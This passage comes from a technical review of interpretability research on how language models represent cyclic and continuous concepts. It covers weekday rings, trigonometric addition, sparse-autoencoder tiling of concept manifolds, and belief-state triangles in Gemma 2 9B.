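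Averaging over all the sentences would have hidden this, because the mean of two clusters on different spokes lies between them. The spokes for neighbouring days are too close together for the clusters to separate cleanly, so the test is weakest where a continuous circle would be most plausible. The full stop may also be a poor place to look, because in ordinary text the ring had shrunk to about a tenth of its size at positions after the day's name.

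In the last test, which used ordinary text, the days formed seven separate clusters once the effect of the preceding text was removed. Gupta and colleagues took 49,678 excerpts of 16 tokens, each ending in a day's name, from a large collection of web pages and analysed about two thirds of them. Activations for one day were scattered over 0.65 radii, not much less than the 0.90 radii between neighbouring days, which initially looked like evidence for a filled-in circle. To find the cause of the scatter, they replaced the last word of each excerpt with each of the other six days and subtracted the average of the seven activations. This reduced the scatter to 0.23 radii. The preceding text had moved all seven days together without turning them around the circle.

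Gupta and colleagues acknowledge that nobody yet knows why regions of low sensitivity form or whether they reliably mark natural activations, and that the sensitivity between the days might depend on how one draws the curve. They also note that they studied only one ring, for a concept with seven discrete values, a limit that matters most for the layer 2 results. The days enter the model as seven fixed tokens, and after two layers the activation on "Monday" has had little opportunity to represent anything but a version of "Monday". One would therefore expect seven separate states at that layer, and the same test on colours or ages might give a different result.

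### Adding with angles

Seven separate points could still take part in a calculation that turns around the circle. Kantamneni and Tegmark (2025), in *Language Models Use Trigonometry to Do Addition*, argued that models do ordinary addition in this way, with numbers in place of days. In GPT-J, Pythia 6.9B and Llama 3.1 8B, they found that the activation for a number a is roughly a combination of a itself and the pairs

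cos(2πa/T), sin(2πa/T) for T = 2, 5, 10 and 100

Each pair places the number on a circle, and counting up by T goes around the circle once. On the circle with period 10, for example, 4, 14 and 24 share a point. The straight component and the circles together form a kind of helix.

To add two numbers, the model would add their angles on every circle. Take 6 + 8:

| Period | Angle of 6 | Angle of 8 | Sum, less full turns | What the sum's angle means |
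|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 0° | 0° | 0° | the answer is even |
| 5 | 72° | 216° | 288° | remainder 4 after division by 5 |
| 10 | 216° | 288° | 144° | the last digit is 4 |
| 100 | 21.6° | 28.8° | 50.4° | the answer is about 14 |

The large circle gives the approximate size of the answer, and the small ones make it exact. A network can add two angles by using products of their sines and cosines, because cos(x + y) = cos x cos y − sin x sin y. On the circle with period 10, this gives (−0.81)(0.31) − (−0.59)(−0.95) = −0.81, which is the cosine of 144 degrees.

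The evidence for the helix representation is good. Kantamneni and Tegmark replaced GPT-J's activation for a number with their fitted helix and measured how much this restored the right answer's score. The helix recovered 7.21 of the 8.34 points that the true activation recovers, while a polynomial curve with as many terms recovered 3.09. They also found that attention heads, mostly in layers 9 to 14, bring both numbers to the last position, the MLPs in layers 14 to 18 build the helix for the sum, and later MLPs turn it into an answer. But they could not isolate the step that combines the angles, so the cosine formula remains a hypothesis. The helix for the sum also had less effect in Llama than in the other two models.

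Months could work the same way on their own circle, with a period of 12. August is at 240 degrees, and adding six months, or 180 degrees, gives 420 degrees. This is the same position as 60 degrees, which is February, so the answer can be found without computing 8 + 6 = 14.

### How Llama adds six months to August

The number 14 does appear inside Llama 3.1 8B. Feucht and colleagues asked the model about months, days and 24-hour times, and gave it plain sums such as "6+8=". For each task, they searched for subspaces of 8 or 16 dimensions that each hold one variable. They trained each subspace so that swapping its contents between two prompts would change the answer as if only that variable had changed. For example, copying the starting month from "six months after October" into "two months after April" should give December.

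At the last position, just before the MLP in layer 18, such swaps of either the starting point or the number of steps worked for more than 95% of calendar prompts. Just after that MLP, swapping the starting month worked about 80 percentage points less often, and swapping the answer now worked almost every time. This MLP therefore does most of the computation that combines the starting point and the number of steps into the answer.

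The transfers between tasks are more convincing, because a trained search can find a subspace that controls the output but isn't the one the model normally uses. When Feucht and colleagues copied the answer from "6+8=" into a question about months, Llama tended to output "February", about as reliably as it normally answers month questions. When they copied the answer from "six months after August" into a plain sum, it tended to output 14 or 114. Over 60% of the transfers in this direction gave the predicted number or that number plus 100, and none gave the name of a month.

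The transfers also produced different numbers in the plain sum for questions with the same answer, such as those with sums of 3 and 15, which both lead to March. A calculation on a twelve-month circle would not have distinguished the two. On month questions that Llama gets wrong, such as "twenty months after October", the transfer still recovered the correct sum (here 30) in 63% of cases. In those cases, Llama had added correctly but failed to turn the number into a month.

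Llama's errors fit this account. The table shows its accuracy by the size of the sum before Llama subtracts any full cycles, counting January and Monday as 1.

| Task | Sum within one cycle | Between one and two cycles | Between two and three cycles |
|---|---|---|---|
| Months | 100% | 68% | 31% |
| Days | 95% | 88% | 25% |
| Hours | 100% | 81% | 18% |

A circle has no start or end, so a model that computed by rotating around one should do no worse on the step from December to January than on the step from June to July. Not every model does worse on the December step, though. Llama 3 8B, a close relative, got nearly every month question right in Engels and colleagues' test, which used a different prompt and compared only the scores of the twelve months.

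Feucht and colleagues then found 28 neurons that do the adding, about 0.2% of the MLP in layer 18. Switching them off reduced accuracy on plain sums from 95% to 24%, while switching off all the other neurons in that MLP reduced it only to 86%. The 28 neurons form groups with periods such as 2, 5 and 10, and each group writes to the number circle with the same period. The circles follow the decimal system for month questions too, and none has period 12.

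Each neuron in this kind of MLP multiplies two values computed from its input. In about 17 of the 28 neurons, one value depends on the starting point and the other on the number of steps. For example, in the hours task, one neuron's first value is active when the starting hour is a multiple of five, and its second when the number of steps is one more than a multiple of five. This is one of the five combinations of remainders for which the sum leaves a remainder of 1 when divided by five. The cosine formula needs products like this, but it is still unclear whether the neurons follow that formula or something closer to a table of cases.

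Feucht and colleagues fitted number circles on plain sums and could also use them to steer the model's answers to calendar questions. They had to stretch the circles to ten times their normal size to get a clear effect, so this is weaker evidence than the transfers.

None of this contradicts the earlier interventions on the weekday circle. Engels and colleagues changed the activation on the day's name, before attention copies the day to the last position. The circle there represents the starting day, so moving along it has the same effect as writing a different day in the prompt. The model does the addition later, at a different position. At the last position, Feucht and colleagues could not reliably find a calendar circle until layers 22 to 25, after the sum was complete. That later circle represents the answer, and Wurgaft and colleagues steered it at layer 28.

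Gupta and colleagues found the same shift when they steered the model on the arithmetic questions. Steering at the day's name worked about 70% of the time up to layer 14 and had stopped working entirely by layer 22. Steering at the answer position had no effect until layer 18 and worked 83% of the time by layer 31.

*Shape Happens* (2025), a study of how models reason about dates and places, concludes by contrast that models actively use such shapes for reasoning, but its noise experiment can't settle this. Adding noise to the subspace that holds a shape for dates cut accuracy from 81% to 45%, while noise in a random subspace changed it by half a point at most. This drop would appear whether or not the model computes with the shape, because noise in the plane of the months makes it hard to tell which month the question is about, and every method of adding needs that information.

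Feucht and colleagues studied only forward steps in one model, so a model might use a different method for questions such as "four months before July". They also did not determine how Llama converts 14 into February, a step that could still involve a circle.

### Circles from word counts

If Llama does not use the circle to add, it needs some other reason to have one. Karkada, Korchinski and colleagues (2026), in *Symmetry in language statistics shapes the geometry of model representations*, trace it to a regularity in text: how often two months appear near each other depends mainly on how far apart they are in the year. They began with word embeddings, simple models that learn one vector per word from such counts and do no reasoning at all. In these models, the dot product of two words' vectors approximates a score for how much more often the words occur together than chance would predict:

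wᵢ · wⱼ ≈ log [P(i, j) / (P(i)P(j))]

An example with four seasons shows why this gives a circle. Suppose a season's score is 1 with itself, 0.5 with each neighbour and 0.2 with the opposite season. Because the scores depend only on the interval between seasons, the principal components of the four vectors are waves around the year. Two of them, a sine and a cosine, complete one cycle per year, and each has variance 1 − 0.2 = 0.8. The third alternates from season to season and has variance 1 − 0.5 − 0.5 + 0.2 = 0.2. The first two components therefore contain 89% of the variance, and a plot of them places the seasons in order around a circle.

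The same argument works for the twelve months or any other evenly spaced cycle, if the scores fall off smoothly with distance. The slow waves then dominate the leading components, and the faster ones add ripples in further dimensions. A sequence with two ends, such as the years of a century, gives an open curve. Karkada and colleagues found the predicted shapes in embeddings trained on Wikipedia and similar shapes inside large language models, but their proofs cover only the embeddings.

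The circle forms even without sentences that mention two months. When Karkada and colleagues deleted the scores for every pair of months, the months (excluding May, which has other meanings) still formed a ring in 1,000-dimensional embeddings. The months get their order from their associations with words like "ski" and "beach", which are also tied to a time of year. Adding a few strongly seasonal words to the months was enough to restore the ring, but adding the number words from "one" to "seventeen" was not.

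The small networks of Prieto and colleagues also develop a ring of months without ever answering a question about dates. When the networks had more dimensions, the directions for the months became nearly perpendicular and the ring disappeared, though the first ten Roman numerals still formed a ring in order. In these networks the ring is a compact way to store words that occur together, but a plot of it would look much like a plot of a circle that a model calculates with.

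Some models do compute with a curve, as Claude 3.5 Haiku does when it counts the characters in a line, but showing this requires an intervention. Prieto and colleagues intervened on two kinds of shape that word statistics cannot explain. They tested the circles in a network that adds numbers modulo a fixed number, and a map that formed in a network trained to give the direction from one American city to another. When they kept only the dimensions that hold these shapes and replaced the rest with averages, accuracy stayed at 94% for the sums and 93% for the cities. When they removed those dimensions instead, accuracy fell to 3% and 22%.

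## Years, colours and temperatures in Llama 3.1: one concept spread over many features

An SAE feature has a single direction, so an SAE needs several features to represent a circle or any other curve. Engels and colleagues expected those features to have similar directions, so they searched for them that way. In *Do Sparse Autoencoders Capture Concept Manifolds?*, from April 2026, Bhalla, Fel and colleagues studied how trained SAEs divide such shapes among their features. In Llama 3.1 8B, they found that a concept usually takes many more features than it has dimensions, and that similar directions were a poor guide to which features represent the same concept.

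The paper covers nine concepts. The texts for six of them came from filled-in templates, such as "They are 40 years old." The texts for formality, sentence length and political bias came from existing datasets, and the political bias dataset was expanded with GPT-5. Activations were taken at layer 19, from the last token of each text. PCA plots showed a line for temperature, another line for age, a circle for days, a helix for years and a bowl-shaped surface for colours, with the hues arranged around the bowl.

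They also tested whether these positions affect the model's output. For temperature, they averaged the activations in each of several ranges, then moved an activation in small straight steps from one average to the next. The probabilities of words from "freezing" to "burning" changed smoothly, which shows that the output depends on the position. However, Gupta and colleagues' work on the weekday ring suggests that the points in between may not occur on real text.

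### When a few features are enough

Bhalla and colleagues assume that an activation is a sum of points from a few manifolds, one for each concept present:

x = m₁ + m₂ + …

They call this model an additive mixture of manifolds. If every manifold is a ray from the origin, the model reduces to the linear representation hypothesis. Otherwise, each manifold lies in a flat subspace of k dimensions, which may be shifted away from the origin. One number specifies a position on a circle, but the circle spans a plane, so k is 2. For a helix, k is 3. They use this model to make the problem precise and don't claim that real networks follow it exactly.

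An SAE captures a manifold if some fixed group S of at most k features reconstructs every point x on it to within a small error ε:

‖x − Σ fᵢ(x)dᵢ‖ ≤ ε, summing over the features i in S

They call this subspace capture, and they proved a theorem about when it happens. Let μ be the largest absolute cosine between any two decoder directions in the dictionary. The theorem requires that k of these directions span the manifold's subspace exactly, that the SAE reconstructs every point to within an error λ, and that

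μ < 1/(2k − 1)

An ideal decoder then captures the manifold with an error of order λ. The limit on μ is 1/3 for a plane and 1/5 for three dimensions.

The ideal decoder replaces the SAE's encoder with a search method, orthogonal matching pursuit. The search picks the direction that best matches the activation, subtracts that direction's contribution, and repeats this on the remainder, refitting the coefficients of all the chosen directions each time. The theorem therefore shows that this search will use the right directions if the dictionary has them, but not that training will produce them or that a trained encoder will select them.

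Real dictionaries are unlikely to meet the limit. The theorem requires every pair of features in the dictionary to have a cosine below 1/3, but in the BatchTopK SAEs that Jin and colleagues trained, the average feature had a cosine of 0.333 with its nearest neighbour. The theorem also applies to only one manifold at a time. If four planes are present at once, the search must find eight directions, and the same rule lowers the limit to 1/15.

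### Non-negative activations

The theorem also lets features have negative activations, which a ReLU rules out. Two perpendicular ReLU features reach only a quarter of their plane, so a circle centred on the origin needs at least three directions. But among any three directions in a plane, two must have an absolute cosine of at least 0.5, which is above the limit of 1/3. So no ReLU SAE can both meet the theorem's conditions and reconstruct such a circle. A ReLU SAE that keeps to the limit can have only two features in the plane, which explain at most 55% of the circle's variance. *Structuring Sparsity* (Fel, Jacobs and colleagues, 2026), a follow-up by many of the same researchers, gives this restriction as a reason to drop the ReLU.

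A ring can be easier to reconstruct if its centre is away from the origin. Suppose the ring has radius 1 and its centre is a distance h from the origin, in a direction perpendicular to the ring's plane. The ring spans three dimensions, and three perpendicular features can reconstruct it without negative activations if h is at least √2. The weekday cone in GPT-2 may well meet this condition.

The proof instead moves the offset into the SAE's bias and works with centred points. But an SAE adds the same bias on every token, while a concept's offset should appear only when the concept is present. This step therefore works for one manifold but not for hundreds that are each present on only some tokens.

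Even when three features would be enough, the sparsity penalty is lower with more. With h = √2, three perpendicular features have a total activation of 2.45 at every point on the ring, while a single feature pointing straight at Monday reconstructs Monday with an activation of 1.73.

### Capture, shattering and dilution

Tiling means covering a manifold with many features, each active on one part of it. Bhalla and colleagues distinguish two forms. In shattering, about one feature is active at each point. In dilution, several features are active at each point, and the active set changes gradually along the manifold. Later work such as *Guided Group Featurizers (GGF)* (2026) uses the same terms.

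| | Features in the group | Active at one point | How pairs of features behave |
|---|---|---|---|
| Capture | about k | all of them | fire together |
| Shattering | many more than k | about one | exclude each other |
| Dilution | many more than k | several | some fire together, others exclude each other |

Fel, Jacobs and colleagues argue that an ordinary sparsity penalty should lead to tiling. The penalty counts every active feature, and reconstructing a k-dimensional concept exactly requires k of them. Tiling, which uses a separate feature for each stretch of the manifold, needs only one active feature at a time but leaves a small error. Eight evenly spaced features, with only the nearest one active, explain 95% of a circle's variance.

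In *Understanding sparse autoencoder scaling in the presence of feature manifolds*, Michaud, Gorton and McGrath trained ReLU SAEs with 4, 8 and 24 features on a plain circle, and all of them tiled it. When the points also varied in their distance from the centre, the SAEs stopped tiling and adding features soon stopped helping. Since the weekday points in GPT-2 vary in this way, the plain circle may exaggerate the tiling problem.

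### A test with known shapes

To see when each outcome occurs, Bhalla and colleagues built data from 48 known manifolds, six versions each of eight types: circles, spheres, tori, Möbius strips, Swiss rolls, helices, flat disks and line segments. They gave each manifold a random orientation in 128 dimensions and made each sample by adding points from four manifolds. They then trained TopK SAEs with 512 features, of which between 3 and 25 could be active at once.

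To measure capture, they took the samples that contained a given manifold. They chose decoder directions one at a time, each time taking the one that explained most of what was left of the manifold's contribution. They then decoded using only the chosen features, with the activations the SAE had given them on the full sample. The score is the share of variance explained:

R² = 1 − Σ‖m − m̂‖² / Σ‖m − m̄‖²

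Here m is the manifold's true contribution to a sample, m̂ is its reconstruction from the chosen features, and m̄ is the average of m. A score near 1 with only k features indicates that those features capture the manifold.

The score was highest when about four features were active and was lower with fewer or more. Bhalla and colleagues interpret this as shattering at the lowest settings, capture in the middle and dilution at the highest.

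The peak at four active features is hard to reconcile with the paper's definition of capture. The 48 manifolds have 2.6 dimensions on average, so the four in a sample need between 10 and 11 active features if each is to have its full group of features active. Four active features allow only one per manifold on average, so the features in the small groups that scored best must largely have been active on different samples rather than together. The statistical links between features, described below, fit the definition better, since they formed the clearest groups with about 8 to 16 active features.

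The data are also easier than a real model's activations. The manifolds have 126 dimensions in total and the space has 128, so there is no superposition by Bhalla and colleagues' criterion, which requires the total to exceed the dimension of the space.

### What the features do in Llama

For Llama 3.1, Bhalla and colleagues trained L1, JumpReLU, TopK, BatchTopK and Matryoshka SAEs, each with 32,768 or 65,536 features, on 500 million tokens. They analysed the SAEs that explained more than 85% of the variance in the activations.

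They repeated the capture test on the nine concepts. Averaged over concepts and SAEs, the explained variance kept rising as they allowed more features, and levelled off only when the number of features was well above the number of dimensions the concepts occupy. They concluded that the SAEs dilute these concepts, spreading each one over many features.

The late levelling-off may also be partly due to texts that vary in more than the concept. The prompts for days combine each day with many different times, and Gupta and colleagues found that the hour lies almost entirely outside the weekday plane. The sentences for the formality and length tests also differ in subject matter. Some of the additional features may represent these other differences.

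Dalili and Mahdavi found a milder excess of features in other models. They clustered decoder directions and divided the number of features in each cluster by the number of principal components needed to explain 80% of its variance. The median ratio was 1.67 in Mistral 7B and 2.18 in GPT-2. A ReLU SAE needs three features to represent a centred plane, which gives a ratio of 1.5 even without redundancy, so the typical cluster can contain little redundancy.

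To see what individual features contribute, Bhalla and colleagues plotted the activations of each SAE's ten most important features against the year in the prompt. These plots are called tuning curves, a term from neuroscience, where they show how a neuron's response varies with a property such as the angle of an edge. Most SAEs had features for the last digit, which fired on every tenth year, and features for the decade. A year like 1987 would activate one feature for the digit 7 and one for the 1980s.

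This arrangement covers a century with 20 features, ten for the last digits and ten for the decades, where one feature per year would take 100. It may also be a correct decomposition. Over a run of whole decades, the last digit is independent of the decade, so if the model stores the two in different dimensions, the year is separable by Engels and colleagues' definition and counts as two concepts. Tokenization may contribute too, because Llama 3.1 splits "1987" into "198" and "7", so the activation at the last token is the one for the digit.

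For days of the week, they decomposed points from throughout the space around the circle and coloured each point by its most active feature. Each day had its own region. One feature per day is an accurate description if the ring consists of seven separate states, so this result is not clear evidence of shattering. Temperature is a better example of a continuous concept split between features. *Can SAEs Capture Neural Geometry?*, a summary by Goodfire, where much of the team works, describes one feature that fires for cold weather at one end of the line and another that fires for extreme heat at the other.

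Different SAEs divided the concepts differently. Their features matched poorly when Bhalla and colleagues compared decoder directions or activations on random text, but their activation patterns agreed closely on the prompts for a single concept. Some agreement is unavoidable, since any SAE that reconstructs the model's activations on these prompts well must preserve the distances between them. The result still suggests that a group of features is more stable than any one of its members.

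### Features that never fire together

If a concept is spread over many features, someone who doesn't already know the concept has to find the group from the features alone. Measures based on features firing together can miss such a group, because its features fire on different inputs. In that case, the absence of joint firing is itself evidence that the features may belong together.

Suppose two features each fire on one in seven weekday tokens. If they were independent, they would fire together on 1/49 of those tokens, or about 200 times in 10,000. A Monday feature and a Tuesday feature never fire together, a difference far too large to be chance.

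The comparison must use only weekday tokens. If one token in a thousand names a weekday, each of these features fires on one token in 7,000. Two independent features that rare would fire together once in 49 million tokens, so finding no such case in a million tokens wouldn't be evidence that the features exclude each other.

Bhalla and colleagues look for both kinds of dependence with an Ising model, which physicists devised to describe magnets. It gives each feature a value s of +1 when it is on and −1 when it is off, and assigns every combination of values a probability:

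p(s) ∝ exp( Σ Jᵢⱼsᵢsⱼ + Σ hᵢsᵢ )

The first sum runs over all pairs of features and the second over single features. The number hᵢ adjusts for how often feature i fires. The coupling Jᵢⱼ is positive if two features tend to fire together and negative if they exclude each other, with all the other features held fixed. In terms of probabilities under that condition,

Jᵢⱼ = ¼ log [ p(both on) · p(both off) / ( p(only i on) · p(only j on) ) ]

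The coupling between two features is zero exactly when they are independent given all the others. Holding the others fixed reveals that the Monday and Tuesday features exclude each other on tokens where a general weekday feature is on. It can also remove indirect links. If features for "oven" and "flour" fire together only because both words occur in recipes, a recipe feature can account for this and leave their coupling near zero. If the SAE has no such feature, the model will wrongly link them directly.

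Bhalla and colleagues fit the couplings by using all the other features to predict whether each feature is on, with a penalty that sets weak couplings to zero. They cluster the features by the size of the couplings, ignoring the sign, so features that exclude each other can also be grouped together. They then keep the groups whose activations have only a few large principal components.

Neuroscientists have used such models on much smaller systems. In *Searching for Collective Behavior in a Large Network of Sensory Neurons*, Tkačik, Marre and colleagues (2014) fitted them to up to 120 neurons from a salamander's retina, which form 7,140 pairs, while a dictionary of 32,768 features has about 537 million. The basic model also describes only pairwise dependencies, a limitation that *Modeling Higher-Order Correlations within Cortical Microcolumns* points out for recordings from the visual cortex.

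In principle, the signs of the couplings also show which regime a group is in. They should be mostly positive for capture, mostly negative for shattering and mixed for dilution. This rule can fail for a ReLU SAE. If three features 120 degrees apart reconstruct a centred circle, only the two features nearest each point fire there. Each pair fires together on a third of the circle, compared with 44% if they were independent. The smallest group that can represent the circle would therefore have negative couplings, and the rule would classify it as shattered.

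### Five ways to group features

Bhalla and colleagues compared the Ising couplings with four simpler measures: the cosine between decoder directions, the probability that one feature fires given that the other does, the correlation between their activations, and pointwise mutual information, which compares how often two features fire together with what chance would predict. They took the top three features for each of the concepts colours, days and temperature, and computed every measure for all pairs. A good measure should give high values to pairs within a concept and low values to pairs from different concepts.

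Ising couplings and the conditional firing probability separated the three concepts most clearly, but decoder cosine and the correlation of activations failed to separate them. Bhalla and colleagues conclude that a concept's features are united by when they fire, and that their directions are uninformative. *When Are Two SAE Latents the Same Feature?* (2026) supports part of this by proving that how similar two features are in direction doesn't constrain how similarly they fire, or vice versa, even if the SAE reconstructs activations perfectly.

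The test is small. Its nine features form only nine pairs that share a concept, and Bhalla and colleagues judged the result by looking at a plot. The Ising model also showed no clear advantage over the conditional probability, which takes much less compute. The success of the conditional probability suggests that the chosen features often fired together, so the test provides little evidence about fully shattered concepts, where the Ising model should help most.

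The failure of cosine similarity is surprising because clustering by it found the weekday circle in GPT-2 and Mistral 7B. The models, layers and SAEs all differ, but the choice of features may matter more. In the capture test, Bhalla and colleagues selected each new feature by how much it explained that the earlier ones had not. If they chose the top three this way, the procedure would have favoured features with dissimilar directions.

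Three features are also too few for the earlier method, which depends on a chain of neighbours. Without Tuesday and Thursday to connect them, the features for Monday, Wednesday and Friday would look unrelated. The result therefore shows that cosine similarity can miss members of a group, but it is weaker evidence that clustering a full dictionary by cosine similarity would fail.

The decoder directions were still useful once the group of features was known. For days and colours, projecting the model's activations onto the span of the group's three decoder directions reproduced the shape better than plotting the reconstructions from those features, which was the method Engels and colleagues had used. Because the projection uses the model's own activations, it shows that the span overlaps with the concept's subspace, even if the feature activations don't preserve the shape.

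### Scientific uncertainty, and the limits of regrouping

Bhalla and colleagues then ran the full Ising procedure on one BatchTopK SAE without specifying which concepts to look for. It recovered separate groups for temperature, colours and political bias. It also found a group they had not known about, whose features fire on scientific text and whose geometry follows the degree of measurement error and imprecision. They present this group as a hypothesis the method can generate and report no intervention on it, so it is unclear whether Llama uses this scale when it writes about uncertain measurements.

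They also warn against relying on the procedure. Many features respond to more than one concept, which blurs the statistics. Diluted concepts also don't form clean clusters, because their couplings have both signs. They found dilution in Llama, so the procedure is least reliable where they most need it. They call regrouping features this way a workaround until there are SAEs whose units are geometric objects. Goodfire likewise reports clear successes but doubts that regrouping features after training is the most efficient approach.

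Tiling could also explain why steering with a single feature often fails. On Bhalla and colleagues' account, one feature describes only part of a manifold, so turning it up pushes the activation off the manifold instead of along it. If an activation starts at Monday on a weekday circle of radius 1, adding one unit of the Tuesday direction moves it halfway to Tuesday's angle but puts it at 1.8 times the radius. Getting within 5 degrees of Tuesday takes more than eight units, which leaves the activation nine times as far from the centre as any real weekday. Moving along the circle requires turning Monday down while turning Tuesday up.

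Bhalla and colleagues did not compare steering with one feature to steering with a whole group, so this explanation is untested. Absorption is another possible cause.

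## Triangles of features in Gemma 2 9B: the search for mixtures of states

A group of features may share a small subspace because they divide up a continuous concept, such as temperature. They may also share one because together they represent uncertainty among several possibilities. Suppose a passage could be in the first, second or third person, and the text so far doesn't settle which. The model could store the three probabilities as a point inside a triangle, where each corner represents certainty that the passage is in one of the three. Levinson (2026), in *Finding Belief Geometries with Sparse Autoencoders*, searched Gemma 2 9B for such triangles and found 13 candidates, five of which passed at least one version of the main test.

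### Probabilities as positions

Three probabilities that sum to 1 contain only two free numbers, so they fit in a plane. Four need a tetrahedron, and the general name for these shapes is a simplex. The probabilities are the point's barycentric coordinates, meaning the weights one gives the corners to reach the point as an average. Put the third-person corner at (0, 0), the first-person corner at (10, 0) and the second-person corner at (0, 10). A model that gives them 60%, 30% and 10% is then at

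0.6·(0, 0) + 0.3·(10, 0) + 0.1·(0, 10) = (3, 1)

and one can recover the three weights from the position (3, 1).

The idea that transformers store beliefs this way comes from Shai, Marzen and colleagues (2024), in *Transformers Represent Belief State Geometry in their Residual Stream*. They trained small transformers on the output of hidden Markov models. Such a process moves at random between hidden states, and the state affects which token it emits. A reader who knows the rules but sees only the tokens can update a row of probabilities η after each token x:

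η′ = ηT⁽ˣ⁾ / (ηT⁽ˣ⁾1)

The entry in row i and column j of the matrix T⁽ˣ⁾ is the probability that the process, when in state i, emits x and moves to state j. The vector 1 is a column of ones, so the division makes the new probabilities sum to 1.

For example, suppose a process has three states, each of which emits its own letter 80% of the time and each other letter 10% of the time. After each letter, the process stays in the same state with 90% probability and moves to each other state with 5% probability. If a reader starts with no idea of the state and sees "A", their belief moves to (0.73, 0.135, 0.135), near the first corner. If "B" follows, the belief moves to about (0.37, 0.52, 0.11).

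For a process like this one, called Mess3, the beliefs after all possible sequences form a fractal inside the triangle. Shai and colleagues used linear regression to predict these beliefs from the transformer's 64-dimensional residual stream, and the same fractal appeared in the resulting plane. It still appeared when they fitted the regression on 20% of the inputs and plotted the rest. When they shuffled the beliefs among the inputs, the regression sent every point to the centre, so the shape did not come from the fitting alone.

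In another process, different beliefs often lead to the same probabilities for the next token. Distances between the transformer's representations matched distances between beliefs with an R² of 0.95, but matched distances between next-token probabilities with an R² of only 0.31. The transformer therefore kept information that matters only for later tokens, although the regression recovered it only when fitted to all the layers together.

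In *Constrained Belief Updates Explain Geometric Structures in Transformer Representations*, Piotrowski, Riechers and colleagues (2025) traced how a transformer trained on Mess3 calculates its beliefs, which the earlier experiment had not shown. Bayesian updating processes one token at a time, whereas attention adds up contributions from all earlier positions at once. Each earlier token contributes a vector pointing towards one corner of the triangle, and the attention it receives falls exponentially with distance. The sum only approximates the correct beliefs and forms a different fractal. After the MLP, the activations closely match the correct beliefs. Piotrowski and colleagues predicted the vectors and attention weights from the equations of the process, so the evidence from the geometry and the circuit agrees in this small model.

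A language model would need to track far more hidden states than it has dimensions, unless it tracked each variable separately. Shai, Amdahl-Culleton and colleagues (2026), in *Transformers learn factored representations*, combined five independent processes into a single stream of tokens. Representing beliefs about every combination of states would take 242 dimensions, while representing five separate beliefs would take two each, or ten in total. The transformers used about ten, with a perpendicular subspace for each process. If language models do the same, it makes sense to look for many small triangles.

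### From 16,384 directions to 13 candidates

Levinson used the Gemma Scope dictionary for layer 20, which has 16,384 features and an L0 of about 68. Levinson first applied k-subspace clustering, which sorts the decoder directions into groups that each lie close to a low-dimensional subspace. The method works like K-means, but with subspaces instead of centres.

PCA finds the best subspace when there is only one group, as *Line Cover and Related Problems* (2025) shows. With two or more groups, the problem is NP-hard, according to *Projective Clustering Product Quantization* (2021), so practical methods look for a good grouping rather than the best one, and their results depend on where they start. Levinson started from a set of widely spread decoder directions and ran the method with 512 groups and with 768.

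Unlike clustering by cosine similarity, this method can group perpendicular or opposite features that lie in one plane. But it assigns every feature to a group, and the groups average 32 or 21 features, so many will contain largely unrelated features.

To look for corners, Levinson next reconstructed activations from one group of features at a time, as Engels and colleagues had done for the weekday circle, and fitted a simplex to these points with AANet. *Finding Archetypal Spaces Using Neural Networks* (van Dijk, Tong and colleagues, 2019) introduced this method. AANet is an autoencoder whose middle layer holds barycentric coordinates. Training penalties push these coordinates to be non-negative and sum to at most 1, and the last corner receives the remainder. Because the encoder and decoder are nonlinear, the simplex can be curved. When van Dijk and colleagues projected a triangle onto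 smaller and smaller spheres, AANet still found its corners after five other methods had failed.

AANet can fit three corners to almost any cloud of points, so Levinson tried two to seven corners and looked for an elbow, a number beyond which extra corners reduce the error much less. Levinson did not count an elbow at two corners, because a line between two points is no different from an ordinary one-dimensional feature. Levinson selected 13 groups of 4 to 26 features each. Eleven appear to be triangles and two appear to have four corners.

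To check the method, Levinson applied it to a small transformer trained on five mixed processes like those of Shai and colleagues in 2026. The method recovered a separate cluster for each process, and the clusters predicted the true beliefs with R² values from 0.31 to 0.89 (mean 0.61). It can therefore find belief geometry that a model really has, though these figures come from the best of many settings. Only three of the five processes have triangular beliefs. The beliefs for the other two fill a disk, so finding them tests the clustering but not the search for corners.

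To estimate how often the method would find triangles where there are none, Levinson also divided the same features at random into groups with the same distribution of sizes. Only three of these null clusters passed the geometric screening. This is weak evidence for the 13 real clusters, because clustering, unlike random division, is designed to group features that share a subspace.

### Do the coordinates predict the next token?

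Features that tile a region can produce a triangle even if the model never represents a mixture. Levinson argues that in this case the best single feature should predict the model's next token as well as the barycentric coordinates do. If the model does represent a mixture, such as 60%, 30% and 10%, a single feature can't encode its two independent proportions, so the coordinates should predict better.

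The barycentric test compares how well barycentric coordinates and single features predict the model's token log-probabilities. Levinson took up to 200 text positions near each corner of the simplex and chose the 50 vocabulary tokens whose log-probabilities varied most across them. For each token, one linear model predicted the log-probability from the coordinates, and others predicted it from one feature at a time. Levinson scored all the models on held-out positions and compared the R² of the coordinates with that of the best feature for each token, then repeated the test on positions in the interior of the simplex.

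Three clusters passed the test near the corners and four passed it in the interior. Two passed both versions, so five clusters passed at least one. The table shows how many of the 50 tokens the coordinates predicted better than any single feature did.

| Cluster | Features | Proposed meaning of the corners | Near corners | Interior |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 512_181 | 26 | content words, function words, specialised terms | 50 | 50 |
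| 512_229 | 22 | simple, formal and complex phrasing | 50 | 29 |
| 512_471 | 10 | simple, third-person formal, instructional | 0 | 42 |
| 512_504 | 22 | function words, nouns, predicates | 0 | 50 |
| 768_596 | 6 | third, first and second person | 49 | 8 |

The coordinates improve moderately on the best feature. For cluster 512_181, R² near the corners rose from 0.54 to 0.61, and for 512_229 it rose from 0.24 to 0.38.

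Levinson reports p-values below 10⁻¹⁵ for the strongest results, from a Wilcoxon signed-rank test on the 50 pairs of scores. With 50 pairs, the smallest possible one-sided p-value is 1/2⁵⁰, or about 10⁻¹⁵, so a value that small means only that the coordinates scored better on every token. The test also treats the tokens as independent, but all 50 scores come from the same text positions, where the probabilities of similar tokens rise and fall together. If the 50 tokens behaved like five independent groups, the smallest possible p-value would be about 0.03. The interior result for 512_229 is weak even if the tokens are independent, because its p-value of 0.003 comes from one of 26 tests on real clusters.

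According to the main text, no null cluster passed either version. The caption of the results table says that one passed in the interior, but the table's rows match the main text, so the caption is probably wrong.

Five real clusters passed and no null ones did, which Levinson treats as the central result, but this doesn't establish much because there were only three null clusters. If five of the 16 clusters passed for reasons unrelated to whether they were real or null, all five would be real about 29% of the time. The null clusters are also mostly larger, with 17, 47 and 51 features. This makes the test harder to pass, because the best of 51 features is more likely to beat the coordinates than the best of six. Size can't be the whole explanation, though, since three of the real clusters that passed have 22 or more features.

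### Why tiling can pass the test

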